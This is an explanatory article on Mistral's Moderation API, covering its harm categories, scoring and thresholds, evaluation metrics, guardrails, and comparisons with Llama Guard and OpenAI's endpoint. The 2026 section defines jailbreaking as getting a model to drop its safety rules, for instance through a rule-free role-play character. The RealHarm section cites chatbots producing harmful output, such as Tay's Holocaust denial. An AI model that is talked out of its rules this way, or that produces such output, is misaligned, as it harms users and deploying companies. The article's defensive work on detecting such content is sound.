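# Mistral's Moderation API: how it classifies harmful text and how well it works

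## What the Moderation API is and how such classifiers are judged

The Mistral Moderation API is an online service that scores text for harmful content. Mistral AI, a French company that develops large language models, launched it on November 7, 2024. A developer (the person or company that builds an application on a model and decides what it may say) sends the service a text or a conversation. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category on a fixed list, including violence and unqualified medical advice, and flags any category with a high enough score. The classifier only scores and flags text, so the developer has to set up any further step, such as blocking a flagged message or passing it to a human reviewer.

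Mistral was already using the API to moderate its chatbot, Le Chat, when it launched the service, according to Mistral AI's announcement post, *Mistral Moderation API* (2024). Mistral built the classifier by fine-tuning Ministral 8B, a small language model with about eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a narrower task. Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024) named this base model the day after the launch, and Mistral AI's *Explore and learn about Mistral's Moderation service*, a tutorial with code, gives the exact version, Ministral 8B 24.10. A small model makes sense because the classifier adds its own cost and delay to those of the main chatbot model.

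The service runs on Mistral's own servers. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* (2024), the reference card for the first model, lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that price, checking a million short chat messages of 50 tokens each costs about $5.

### The 2024 model and its replacement

The service has run on two classifiers. The first, mistral-moderation-2411 (the 2024 model), had nine categories. Mistral AI's *Changelog* lists its release under November 6, 2024, a day before the public announcement. The second, mistral-moderation-2603 (the 2026 model), has eleven categories. The *Changelog* lists it under March 12, 2026, but its reference card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), gives the date as March 1 and lists the model as free.

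Mistral deprecated the 2024 model on March 31, 2026, according to Mistral AI's current documentation, *Moderation & Guardrailing*. On the old model's page, *Mistral Moderation 2411*, Mistral now tells users to migrate to the new model.

Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model stays accessible until its retirement date, after which requests to it fail with a 404 ("not found") error. Mistral gives six months' notice for models in general availability, meaning those it considers ready for production. If that notice ran from March 31, Mistral could have retired the 2024 model from September 30, 2026. It is unclear whether it did, because the changelog has no entry on the model's retirement and Mistral AI's *Models Overview* lists it in a table of "deprecated or retired" models without distinguishing the two. As of early December 2026, a developer would have to send the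 old model a request and check for a 404 error to find out.

Older applications may also have switched models without any change to their code. The tutorial's examples call "mistral-moderation-latest" rather than a fixed version, and under the lifecycle policy such a name automatically switches to the newest generally available model. An application written this way in 2024 should now be using the 2026 model. Accuracy results obtained under that name in 2025 are probably for a different classifier from the current one.

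### What a moderation classifier does

In a chatbot, a moderation classifier can check what the user writes before the main model receives it, or check the model's reply before the user sees it. A Mistral AI tutorial demonstrates both. In the first example, a user expresses hatred for a woman and her "odious face" and proposes taking revenge. The classifier flags the message for hate and discrimination and for violence and threats. In the second, a user asks the chatbot to reverse the string "eid dluohs uoy". The chatbot does so, and the classifier flags the exchange, including the reply, for violence. The request looks like gibberish until the main model reverses it, which suggests a reason to check outputs, but the tutorial does not run the classifier on the request alone, so it is unclear whether an input check would have missed it.

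A guardrail is a check of this kind placed around a language model, where it can block or change inputs or outputs. Since March 2026, developers have been able to turn on guardrails within an ordinary request to a Mistral chat model, and the 2026 moderation model then screens the request automatically. According to Mistral AI, these guardrails cover only inputs, so developers who also want to screen replies must still send them to the Moderation API separately.

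The classifier can also be used without a chatbot, since it accepts any raw text. A forum or an online game can score its users' posts and hold flagged ones for a moderator. Silicon Republic discussed Mistral's launch alongside moderation problems at Roblox, a video game platform, and Telegram, a messaging app, where the concern is largely what people send to one another. Mistral's own material is mostly about applications built on language models.

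The older tool for all of these jobs is the word filter, which compares a message with a list of banned words. A word filter is cheap, and a developer can see exactly why it blocked something. But it only matches the letters in words and ignores their meaning. A filter that bans "die" would catch the chatbot's reversed reply above, but also "my phone is about to die" and a great deal of ordinary German, in which *die* is a word for "the". In the revenge message, the only word likely to be on a list is "hate", and the message would still be a threat without it.

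A classifier built from a language model processes the whole sentence, and in a conversation the earlier turns too, so the same word can lead to a high score in one context and a low score in another. The drawback is that the developer gets a score for each category but no explanation for it.

Mistral AI illustrates the point about meaning with a small experiment in the tutorial. It turns 500 ordinary chatbot prompts and 500 harmful strings into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. When the embeddings are reduced to two dimensions and plotted, the two groups appear in opposite corners. This is weak evidence about the classifier. The embeddings come from a different Mistral model, and the two sets differ in more than harmfulness. One consists of requests to a chatbot, and the other of things an attacker would like a chatbot to produce. A model that detected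 only this difference in style might well produce the same plot.

How does a model built to produce text end up producing a score? The launch post calls the 2024 model an "LLM classifier" and leaves it there. Mistral has, however, explained the step for another of its classifiers, in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Shieldstral is a separate model, which Mistral released in August 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The developer writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, for example whether a text promotes physical violence, and supplies the text to judge. A language model computes a raw number, the logit, for every token that it might produce next. Shieldstral uses only the logits for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a score:

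score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the two logits are equal, the score is 0.5. If "yes" has a logit of 2 and "no" a logit of 0, the score is 0.88. Shieldstral is a policy-adaptive classifier, meaning it takes its rules as written text at the time of use, whereas the Moderation API has a fixed list of categories. The 2024 and 2026 models may compute their scores differently. All of these models give the developer a number, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which a text gets flagged.

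### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 messages, 10 of which human reviewers labeled harmful. The classifier flags 12 messages, and 8 of those are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Accuracy is a poor guide when harmful messages are rare. The classifier got 94 of the 100 messages right, but one that never flagged anything would have got 90 right. Researchers therefore use other measures.

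Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful. Here it is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that get flagged, 8 out of 10, or 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A classifier that flagged all 100 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be only 0.18.

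The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that get flagged, here 4 out of 90, or 4.4%. People easily confuse it with one minus precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are harmless, here 4 out of 12, or 33%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 4.4% even though a third of the flagged messages its customers' moderators review are harmless.

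The gap widens as harmful messages become rarer. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, receives 10,000 messages of which only 100 are harmful, it catches 80 of them but also flags 440 (4.4%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision is then 80 out of 520, or 15%. So developers can learn little about precision on live traffic from a company's internal test figures, such as those Mistral publishes, unless the mix of harmful and harmless messages is similar.

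### Moving the threshold

Say that the figures above came from a threshold of 0.5. The developer can raise or lower it without retraining anything. With invented but consistent numbers for the same 100 messages, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Flagged | Harmful among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 6 | 86% | 60% | 0.71 | 1.1% |
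| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 90% | 0.60 | 12.2% |

Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, since every message above the old threshold is also above the new one. Precision usually falls, because the classifier scored the extra messages as less likely to be harmful. F1 is highest at 0.5, but it gives equal weight to precision and recall, and many developers would not. Developers of a service for teenagers in distress might accept the 0.2 row, with its 11 false flags, to catch one more message about suicide. Developers of a tool for crime novelists would more likely choose 0.8.

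AUC-PR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds in one number. The calculation ranks the messages from the highest score to the lowest and moves the threshold down past them one at a time. Each of the ten harmful messages it passes raises recall by a tenth, and the precision at that point is the height of the curve. If the harmful messages are at places 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 18 and 40 in the ranking, which fits the table above, precision is 1/1 at the first of them, 5/6 at the fifth, 8/12 at the eighth and 10/40 at the last. The average over all ten, 0.79, is the AUC-PR as usually calculated.

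A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.10, the share of harmful messages in the set, so 0.79 is a good result here. The same score would be barely better than chance on a test set where three quarters of the messages were harmful.

Mistral AI's launch post reports AUC-PR for each category but does not define it. AUC-PR is a sensible measure for comparing classifiers on the same test set because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is less useful to a developer, who has to run the classifier at one particular threshold, where two classifiers with the same AUC-PR can perform quite differently.

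All of these measures also depend on what the reviewers counted as harmful. Mistral AI's tutorial gives a request for advice on investing in a technology start-up as an example of a safe message, but the classifier flags it under the financial category. The flag is a false positive according to the tutorial's label, but it is correct according to the category's definition, which covers any attempt to get tailored financial advice. A bank that doesn't want its chatbot to give investment tips would count the flag as a success, while a start-up that sells an investment assistant would have to switch the category off.

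## How a message is scored and flagged

A developer can send text to the Moderation API through two endpoints (server addresses for different kinds of request). The raw-text endpoint takes a string or a list of strings and scores each one separately, which suits forum posts or product reviews. The conversation endpoint takes a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the user or the assistant (the chatbot). It scores only the last message and uses the earlier ones as context.

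Mistral AI trained the classifier this way because what counts as undesirable depends heavily on context. The question "How many would I need?" is harmless after a discussion of eggs for a cake, but it may signal an emergency after one about sleeping pills. The raw-text endpoint would give it the same scores in both cases.

Mistral's documentation is inconsistent about which message counts as the "last message." Mistral AI's *Moderation* tutorial says the service classifies the last *user* message. *Moderation API*, a copy of Mistral's earlier documentation, says it classifies the last turn of the conversation, and the sample request there ends with an assistant's reply.

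The second version is almost certainly right, judging by *system level guardrails*, a copy of a Mistral notebook with its printed results. A user writes "Burn down the church", and a Mistral chat model refuses in three different ways. Each refusal scores 0.00 in all nine categories, even though one includes suicide-prevention phone numbers. The user's message would very likely have scored higher. An application that checks only replies could therefore miss a user's request for help with arson if the chatbot refuses it. To screen both sides, the developer has to call the API once after the user's message and again after the reply.

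The 2026 model accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel, so most conversations fit in full. Mistral AI advertises strong performance on long conversations but gives no figures to support the claim.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

For each text, the service returns a score and a true-or-false flag for every category. The sample in Mistral AI's current documentation sends two strings to the raw-text endpoint. The first is a remark about the lovely weather, and its highest score is 0.0002. In the second, the speaker is confident that "we should start planning how we are going to take over the world":

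| Category | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and criminal content | 0.97 | True |
| Violence and threats | 0.01 | False |
| Hate and discrimination | 0.0005 | False |
| Financial | 0.0002 | False |
| Law | 0.0002 | False |
| The other four | Below 0.0001 | False |

The scores don't have to add up to 1 (those for the weather remark total far less), and the classifier can flag a text for several categories or for none. A score measures how strongly the classifier associates a text with a category, not how severe the text is. Most people would read the sentence that scored 0.97 as a joke. Its low violence score makes sense because it mentions no injury and threatens nobody in particular.

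The flag is true when the score reaches the threshold for that category. Mistral chooses the thresholds for "optimal performance" on its internal test set, but publishes neither the thresholds nor the measure it optimizes. Developers can instead apply their own thresholds to the scores, which Mistral recommends for anyone with a specific aim, such as fewer false positives.

### The nine original categories

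The table below summarizes the 2024 model's categories, following the definitions in *Moderation API*. The last column contains suggested responses for a typical application, since Mistral leaves that choice to the developer.

| Category | What it covers | Reasonable response to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Explicit descriptions or promotion of sexual activity, nudity or sexual services; non-explicit medical and educational material is generally exempt | Block, except on a service for adults |
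| Hate and discrimination | Prejudice or hostility toward people because of a protected characteristic such as religion or disability, including slurs and persistent harassment | Block, or hold for a moderator who can recognize a quotation |
| Violence and threats | Physical violence that a text describes, glorifies, incites or threatens | Review threats quickly; allow news and fiction |
| Dangerous and criminal content | Promotion of, or instructions for, crimes and extremely hazardous behavior, from making explosives to fraud | Block instructions; review the rest |
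| Self-harm | Encouragement, methods or plans for self-injury, suicide or eating disorders, including statements of intent | Offer crisis resources to a person at risk; remove encouragement of others |
| Health | Detailed or tailored medical advice, or an attempt to get it | Give general information and suggest a doctor |
| Financial | The same for financial advice | Give general information, or allow it on an investment service |
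| Law | The same for legal advice | Give general information and suggest a lawyer |
| Personally identifiable information (PII) | Requests for, or disclosure of, details such as names, addresses and account numbers | Mask the details before storing or showing the text |

The first five categories cover harmful content, and Mistral's *Moderation* tutorial singles them out as the ones to monitor carefully. The other four catch much that is harmless in itself. A customer who gives a delivery address is sharing personal data, and a doctor who answers a patient's question online is giving tailored medical advice. At launch, Mistral presented the advice categories as protection against "unqualified advice" from language models, but the definitions don't mention qualifications, and a classifier can't check whether the writer has a medical license.

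Combining all the flags into a single "harmful" verdict is therefore a mistake. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025), which tested several companies' moderation services on Moroccan Arabic, counted a text as toxic if any category was flagged. Taken literally, this rule would count a comment as toxic for containing a phone number.

Flags for the first five categories also need some interpretation. A war report can meet the definition of violence, which includes descriptions of it. The self-harm category covers both messages from users who intend to kill themselves and messages urging someone else to do so. An application that silently deleted a message from a suicidal user could do serious harm.

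The classifier does not always follow the written definitions. Mistral counts the hate flag on the tutorial's revenge message as correct, but by the written definition it looks like a false positive. The speaker hates one woman for something she did, and nothing in the message ties that hatred to a protected characteristic.

### Handling two of Mistral's examples

In the tutorial's investment example, the API flagged the question as financial before anyone had given advice, and no other category scored high. For most chatbots, it makes sense to let such a question through, because blocking it would turn away users who would have been satisfied with a general answer. The developer can use the flag to add an instruction for the main model, for example to explain the general risks of start-ups without recommending one, and then check the reply.

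A higher threshold won't help with the remark about taking over the world. It scores 0.97, so a threshold of 0.95 would still flag it, and a developer who set the threshold higher would start to miss real requests for help with crimes. More context might help. If the remark comes up during a board game, the conversation endpoint gives the classifier the earlier turns, though Mistral has not published a test of this example. A chatbot could answer the remark and log the flag, and a forum could hold the post for a moderator, but suspending an account over one such flag would be hard to justify.

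### What changed in 2026

The 2026 model splits "dangerous and criminal content" into two categories and adds jailbreaking, for a total of eleven. The other eight definitions are unchanged.

The split lets developers set a different threshold for each of the two new categories. This is useful because many texts belong in only one of them. Tax fraud, for example, is a crime that puts nobody in physical danger, and a dare to hold one's breath underwater for as long as possible is dangerous but usually legal.

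The wording also became broader. The old category covered content that "promotes or provides instructions for" crimes and hazards, while both new ones cover content that "describes or promotes" them. Under a literal reading, a newspaper report of a burglary now counts as criminal content. Mistral has not said whether the new model flags more such texts, so a developer who runs a news site would need to test it to find out.

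Jailbreaking means trying to get a language model to ignore its safety rules, for instance by asking it to play a character who has none. It is the only one of the eleven categories that describes what a user is trying to do to a model rather than what a text contains, so it is useful for checking messages to a chatbot but largely irrelevant to forum posts. A developer can refuse a flagged message, or log it and look for accounts that keep trying. Because the definition mentions role-playing scenarios, services built around interactive fiction may see false positives.

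The documentation is partly out of date. Its raw-text sample names the 2026 model but shows the nine old categories, with dangerous and criminal content still combined. Its guardrail sample shows all eleven current categories. Most likely, Mistral updated the model's name in the raw-text sample but not the output. If so, the score of 0.97 came from the 2024 model, and the 2026 model may score the sentence differently.

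A program that uses category names copied from the raw-text sample will find nothing under "dangerous_and_criminal_content" in a response with eleven categories. Depending on its code, the program may crash, or it may treat the missing flag as false and let everything in the category through, which is worse because nobody would notice.

### Guardrails inside a model request

Mistral now recommends its built-in "custom guardrails" over separate calls to the Moderation API. With guardrails, developers don't have to write code to act on the scores. They can attach guardrails to a single chat request, a stored conversation or an agent (a saved model configuration). Guardrails attached to an agent apply to every conversation with it unless a request overrides them.

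In one example from Mistral AI, a user asks how far the Moon is from Earth, and the request sets thresholds of 0.1 for sexual content and self-harm. All eleven scores in the published output are below 0.0001, so the chat model answers as usual, and the API returns the scores with the answer.

Setting a category's threshold to 1 disables it. The developer can also have the guardrail ignore all unlisted categories. Otherwise, the classifier evaluates those categories too, using thresholds that Mistral's documentation does not give. They may be Mistral's usual thresholds, in which case a medical chatbot whose developer set only the sexual threshold might refuse ordinary health questions. However, hate and violence have a threshold of 1 in the sample refusal, which could mean that the developer disabled them or that unlisted categories are off by default. Setting all eleven thresholds explicitly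 is safer.

If any category reaches its threshold, the request fails with a 403 ("forbidden") error and the chat model never receives it. In Mistral's sample, a text scores 0.3 for sexual content against a threshold of 0.1, which is enough to block the request. The error message lists the score and threshold for each category, so an application can respond differently to each. For example, it could show a crisis line to a user whose message triggered the self-harm category and a short refusal to one who asked for pornography.

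The check can also fail, for instance during an outage. If the developer has turned on "block_on_error", Mistral then blocks the request and returns error code 3201. The application should recognize this code so that it doesn't tell users they broke the rules when the check failed. With the setting off, the request presumably goes ahead unscreened. A service for children should probably turn the setting on, even though its chatbot will stop working whenever the classifier does. A company whose chatbot helps staff find documents might prefer to leave it off.

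Guardrails are poorly suited to the advice categories because they screen only the input. Mistral meant those categories to cover bad advice in a chatbot's replies, which a guardrail can prevent only by refusing the user's question.

Checking replies takes a separate call to the Moderation API. Mistral AI's *Implementing System-Level Guardrails with Mistral API*, the original of the notebook with the church example, shows one way to do it:

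1. The chat model writes three replies to the same message.
2. The classifier scores each reply, with the user's message as context.
3. The program takes each reply's highest score in any category and picks the reply for which this number is lowest.
4. If that number is 0.2 or more, the user gets a stock apology instead.

If the highest scores for the three replies were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.04, the user would see the third reply. This method can produce an acceptable reply when the model's first attempt is bad, but it requires generating and checking three replies for every message. It also uses all nine categories by default, so a law firm's chatbot would repeatedly apologize when its replies contained legal information. Mistral tells developers to choose their own categories and threshold.

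### Mistral's accuracy figures

Mistral has published two sets of accuracy figures, both from an internal test set. The launch post gives the 2024 model's AUC-PR for each category, but only in a chart image. The documentation gives ranges for precision and recall across the categories:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier documentation (2024 model) | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.99 |
| Current documentation | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

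The current page describes the 2026 model, so the new ranges are probably for that model, although Mistral does not say so. If they are, the best results improved and the worst stayed about the same. In the weakest categories, one flag in five is wrong and the classifier misses three harmful texts in ten, a recall of 0.7. Mistral does not identify those categories, which matters because a recall that low would be a serious problem for self-harm but only a nuisance for financial advice.

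The false positive rate also can't be calculated from the ranges, because it depends on how many harmless texts were in the test set. If a category has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7, then in a test set with 1,000 harmful texts, the classifier catches 700 and wrongly flags 175 harmless ones. The false positive rate is 17.5% if the set also has 1,000 harmless texts, and 1.9% if it has 9,000. Mistral's published figures are consistent with both cases. On a service where one message in a hundred is harmful, about 4% of the flags would be correct in the first case and 27% in the second.

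The size of the test set also matters, particularly for the perfect scores at the top of the ranges, because a classifier would have a recall of 1.0 whether it caught all of 20 harmful texts or all of 20,000.

Mistral has not disclosed the size of the test set, its mix of harmful and harmless texts, its languages or who labeled it. It has not described the training data either, beyond naming eleven languages for the 2024 model. Mistral chose its thresholds for their performance on an internal test set. If it then measured precision and recall on the same texts, the figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new ones.

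### Why a new model can upset old thresholds

Mistral warns that it intends to keep improving the classifier and that custom rules based on its scores may need recalibration. A threshold is only meaningful for the model that produced the scores. Suppose a developer flags self-harm at 0.2, and a new model gives every text half its old score. The ranking of the texts, and therefore the AUC-PR, stays the same. But a message that used to score 0.3 now scores 0.15, and the application lets it through without raising an error. This could happen even if the new model ranks texts better than the old one.

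New releases are a risk mainly for developers who followed Mistral's advice to use the raw scores. Those who rely on its flags face less risk, because Mistral can adjust its own thresholds with each release. The 2026 revision split the category for dangerous and criminal content in two, so developers who had set a threshold for it need to set new ones. Mistral also tells developers with guardrails built on the 2024 model to move them to a new configuration format.

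Developers can control when they switch models by requesting a dated version, such as mistral-moderation-2603, instead of "mistral-moderation-latest". If they also keep a few hundred labeled messages from their application's traffic, they can run the old and new models on those messages and choose new thresholds before switching. They will still have to switch eventually, because Mistral retires its old models.

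## Comparison with Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Two well-known alternatives to Mistral's service are Llama Guard, a series of classifiers from Meta, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Meta publishes Llama Guard's weights, so developers can run it on their own hardware. Mistral and OpenAI run their classifiers on their own servers.

The table below compares the current versions. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. OpenAI's endpoint still uses a classifier from September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

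| | Mistral's 2026 model | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Mistral's servers | Any machine with a suitable GPU | OpenAI's servers |
| Output | A score and a flag for each category | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the violated categories | A score and a flag for each category, plus an overall flag |
| Categories | 11, fixed | 14 by default, which the developer can edit | 13, fixed |
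| Images | No | Yes, together with text | Yes, for six categories |
| Conversation context | Yes | Yes | No format for earlier turns |
| Declared languages | Not listed (11 for the 2024 model) | English and seven others | No list, but OpenAI reports gains in 40 |
| Price | Free | Free to download, but needs hardware | Free, with rate limits |

Running a classifier in-house keeps private messages inside the organization, which may matter to a hospital or a law firm. The model also never changes unless the developer replaces it, so old thresholds stay valid. Developers who don't want to manage hardware can pay a hosting company instead. DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists a price of $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $0.10 for Mistral's 2024 model. The difference in cost per message is larger, because every request to Llama Guard also includes its list of categories, which can be much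 longer than the message.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a language model that outputs its classification as text. The developer's prompt specifies whether to classify the user's or the chatbot's message, lists the categories, includes the conversation and sets the output format. Llama Guard then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories on a second line. Like Mistral's conversation endpoint, it classifies only the last message and uses the earlier ones as context.

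*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the first version, describes a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, under criminal planning.

Because the categories are part of the prompt, a developer can delete, reword or add categories without retraining the model. That makes Llama Guard a policy-adaptive classifier, although Meta trained it mainly on one list. To teach the first version to follow whatever list it received, Inan and colleagues altered some training examples. In some, they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model trained this way should label a threat of violence "safe" if the developer has left violence off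 the list.

The first word of Llama Guard's answer is either "safe" or "unsafe". The answer includes no score, but a developer who runs the model can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as one, much as with Shieldstral. This single score covers the whole list of categories. To get separate scores for 14 categories, the developer would have to run Llama Guard 14 times with one category in the prompt each time, whereas Mistral and OpenAI return all their scores at once.

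### How OpenAI's endpoint returns scores

OpenAI's endpoint is closer to Mistral's in design. The developer sends a text, an image or both, and gets back a score between 0 and 1 and a flag for each category. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war movie is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. Like Mistral, OpenAI warns that rules based on scores may need recalibration.

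Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories, including hate and harassment, apply only to text, so an image sent without text always scores 0 for them. A picture of a racist slogan would get a hate score of 0, which a developer could misread as meaning that the image contains no hate speech.

Developers can also request moderation within an ordinary call to an OpenAI chat model. Unlike Mistral's guardrails, this option scores the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message and does not block anything, so developers have to write code that acts on the scores. If the application streams the reply word by word, the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, when the user may already have read it.

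### What the categories cover

OpenAI's endpoint has no equivalent of Mistral's categories for advice and personal data. Llama Guard has covered both since at least version 3, which Meta released a few months before Mistral launched its moderation API.

The definitions differ, though. Llama Guard puts financial, medical and legal advice into one category, so a law firm that wants to allow legal information but not medical advice would have to rewrite the category's description. With Mistral's service, the firm could ignore the flag for law. Llama Guard's category covers advice in the chatbot's reply, while Mistral's categories also cover attempts to get advice.

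Llama Guard 4's personal data category covers only sensitive, nonpublic information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, according to Meta's model card, hosted by NVIDIA. It probably excludes a customer's delivery address, which Mistral's category includes. Mistral's category is more useful for masking data in logs, and Llama Guard's for catching leaks that could hurt someone.

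The other two classifiers also make distinctions that Mistral's does not. OpenAI separates statements of intent to self-harm from instructions and encouragement, while Mistral puts all of these in one category. OpenAI and Meta each have a category for sexual content involving children. Mistral has only a general sexual category, so an adult service that turned that category off would have to rely on the criminal category to catch such material. Llama Guard also covers defamation, intellectual property and false information about elections, though Meta warns that judging these may require up-to-date facts that the model lacks.

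Mistral's 2026 model is the only one of the three with a jailbreaking category. Meta offers a separate model for that purpose, Llama Prompt Guard 2.

### Why companies' own tests mislead

The text of Mistral's launch post names no competitor. A comparison by Mistral might not have settled much anyway, judging by the results that Inan and colleagues published for the first Llama Guard in 2023. They measured AUC-PR on test sets from different sources:

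| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Meta's, chatbot replies | 0.953 | 0.769 |
| OpenAI's | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 |

Llama Guard easily beat OpenAI's moderation endpoint on Meta's test set and narrowly lost to it on OpenAI's, most likely because each test set follows the rules of the company that made it. Meta's in-house team labeled about 14,000 messages and replies according to Llama Guard's categories. Meta then trained the model on three quarters of them and tested it on the rest. On user messages about guns and illegal weapons, OpenAI's endpoint had an AUC-PR of 0.035, against 0.798 for Llama Guard, because it had no category for weapons at the time, not because it was bad at detecting the content it did cover.

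On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding a few examples for each OpenAI category to the prompt raised its score to 0.872, and it overtook OpenAI's endpoint.

ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, is the fairest of these tests because neither company had trained on it. Llama Guard's lead there was small. Both scores are much lower than on the other sets, but AUC-PR depends on the share of harmful texts, so scores can be reliably compared only within a row.

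All these models are now out of date, but moderation models are still hard to compare. In the model card for Llama Guard 4, Meta says it doesn't publish comparisons with competitors because their classifiers follow different policies. OpenAI reports AUC-PR from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content on its own test set. A developer can't meaningfully compare these numbers with Mistral's precision of 0.8 to 1.0, because the measures, the texts and the definitions of harm all differ.

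### RealHarm: a test on real chatbot failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, April 2025) offers a better comparison because a third party ran all three classifiers on the same texts. The researchers work at Giskard AI, a company that tests AI systems. From more than 700 reported incidents, they selected 68 conversations in which a chatbot had embarrassed or harmed the company that deployed it. In one, Microsoft's Tay claimed that the Holocaust was made up. In another, Meta's BlenderBot described a Dutch politician as a terrorist.

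The researchers also produced a corrected version of each conversation. A language model drafted harmless replies, the researchers edited them, and the user's messages stayed the same. They then ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models on all 136 conversations. The table shows selected results, with rates calculated from the published counts.

| System | Failures caught (of 68) | False alarms (of 68) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
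|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's 2024 model | 29 | 19 | 43% | 28% | 60% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 | 43% | 18% | 71% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 8 | 0 | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Azure AI Content Safety with Prompt Shield | 33 | 1 | 49% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 | 90% | 7% | 92% |

The paper reports a false positive rate of 39.58% for Mistral, but that figure is one minus precision, which is the 19 false alarms divided by the 48 conversations Mistral flagged.

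A classifier that flagged 28% of conversations at random would catch about 28% of the failures, so Mistral's 43% is only slightly better than chance. Azure, Microsoft's moderation service, caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI's endpoint missed nearly all the failures but raised no false alarms. A high threshold may partly explain this, and if so, a developer could catch more failures by lowering it. It is hard to tell because Le Jeune and colleagues did not report AUC-PR.

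The sample is small. Mistral caught 29 of the 68 harmful conversations, so its true recall on conversations of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 54%. OpenAI raised no false alarms, but its true false positive rate could be as high as 5%. OpenAI's lower recall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between Mistral's 19 false alarms and Llama Guard's 12 might be. The researchers warn against using RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

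There are also several reasons to doubt that the test was a fair measure of Mistral's classifier:

- More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which no Mistral category covers. Some of these also involved other harms, as Tay's did. But if all 29 catches came from the remaining two thirds, Mistral caught about 64% of the failures it had a realistic chance of catching.
- The paper does not say whether flags for advice or personal data counted. If they did, some false alarms may have been correct by Mistral's definitions. The corrected BlenderBot conversation, for example, still gives the politician's full name, which literally fits the category for personal data.
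- The researchers treated classifiers differently depending on whether they could handle conversations. For those that could not, such as OpenAI's, they checked only the chatbot's messages in the corrected versions. For those with full support, they replayed the whole conversation. Mistral's API falls in between, and the paper does not make clear which method they used for it. If they replayed the conversations, an offensive message from a user could have counted as a false alarm for Mistral but not for OpenAI.

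The corrected conversations are also harder to classify than everyday traffic, because many contain a provocative question from the user. Mistral's false positive rate on ordinary customer-service chats would probably be well below 28%.

Llama Guard's result also calls for caution, because Llama Guard was used together with Prompt Guard, which detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot. The paper also cites the model card for Llama Guard 2, which is two versions behind the current one.

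GPT-4o did far better than any of the dedicated classifiers, but it had an advantage similar to Llama Guard's on Meta's test set, because its prompt listed RealHarm's own types of failure, including misinformation, and told it to consider the whole conversation. A general-purpose model also costs more and responds more slowly. Still, the result suggests that the classifiers did poorly in large part because their categories didn't match RealHarm's. A developer worried mainly about a chatbot inventing a refund policy would not solve the problem by switching from Mistral to Llama Guard or OpenAI, because none of the three has a category for it.

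The test took place almost a year before Mistral released the 2026 model. That model has a jailbreaking category, which might catch some of the incidents in which users manipulated a chatbot, but it still has no category for misinformation.

### The claim about eleven languages

Of the 68 failure conversations in RealHarm, 64 were in English, so they provide little evidence of how the classifiers handle other languages. Mistral AI says its 2024 model is "natively multilingual" and was trained on Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

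This claim is about training and doesn't establish that the classifier works equally well in all eleven languages. The text of the launch post gives no results for individual languages. Mistral AI's current moderation documentation does not list languages for the 2026 model.

The copy of Meta's model card on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page reports a recall of 69% in English but an average of only 43% across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The false positive rate also falls, from 11% to 3%. Llama Guard therefore flags a smaller share of both harmful and harmless text in those languages, and a lower threshold might recover some of the harmful text it misses. Mistral's classifier may or may not have the same weakness, so a developer with French and Korean users would need to test each language separately and might need different thresholds for them.

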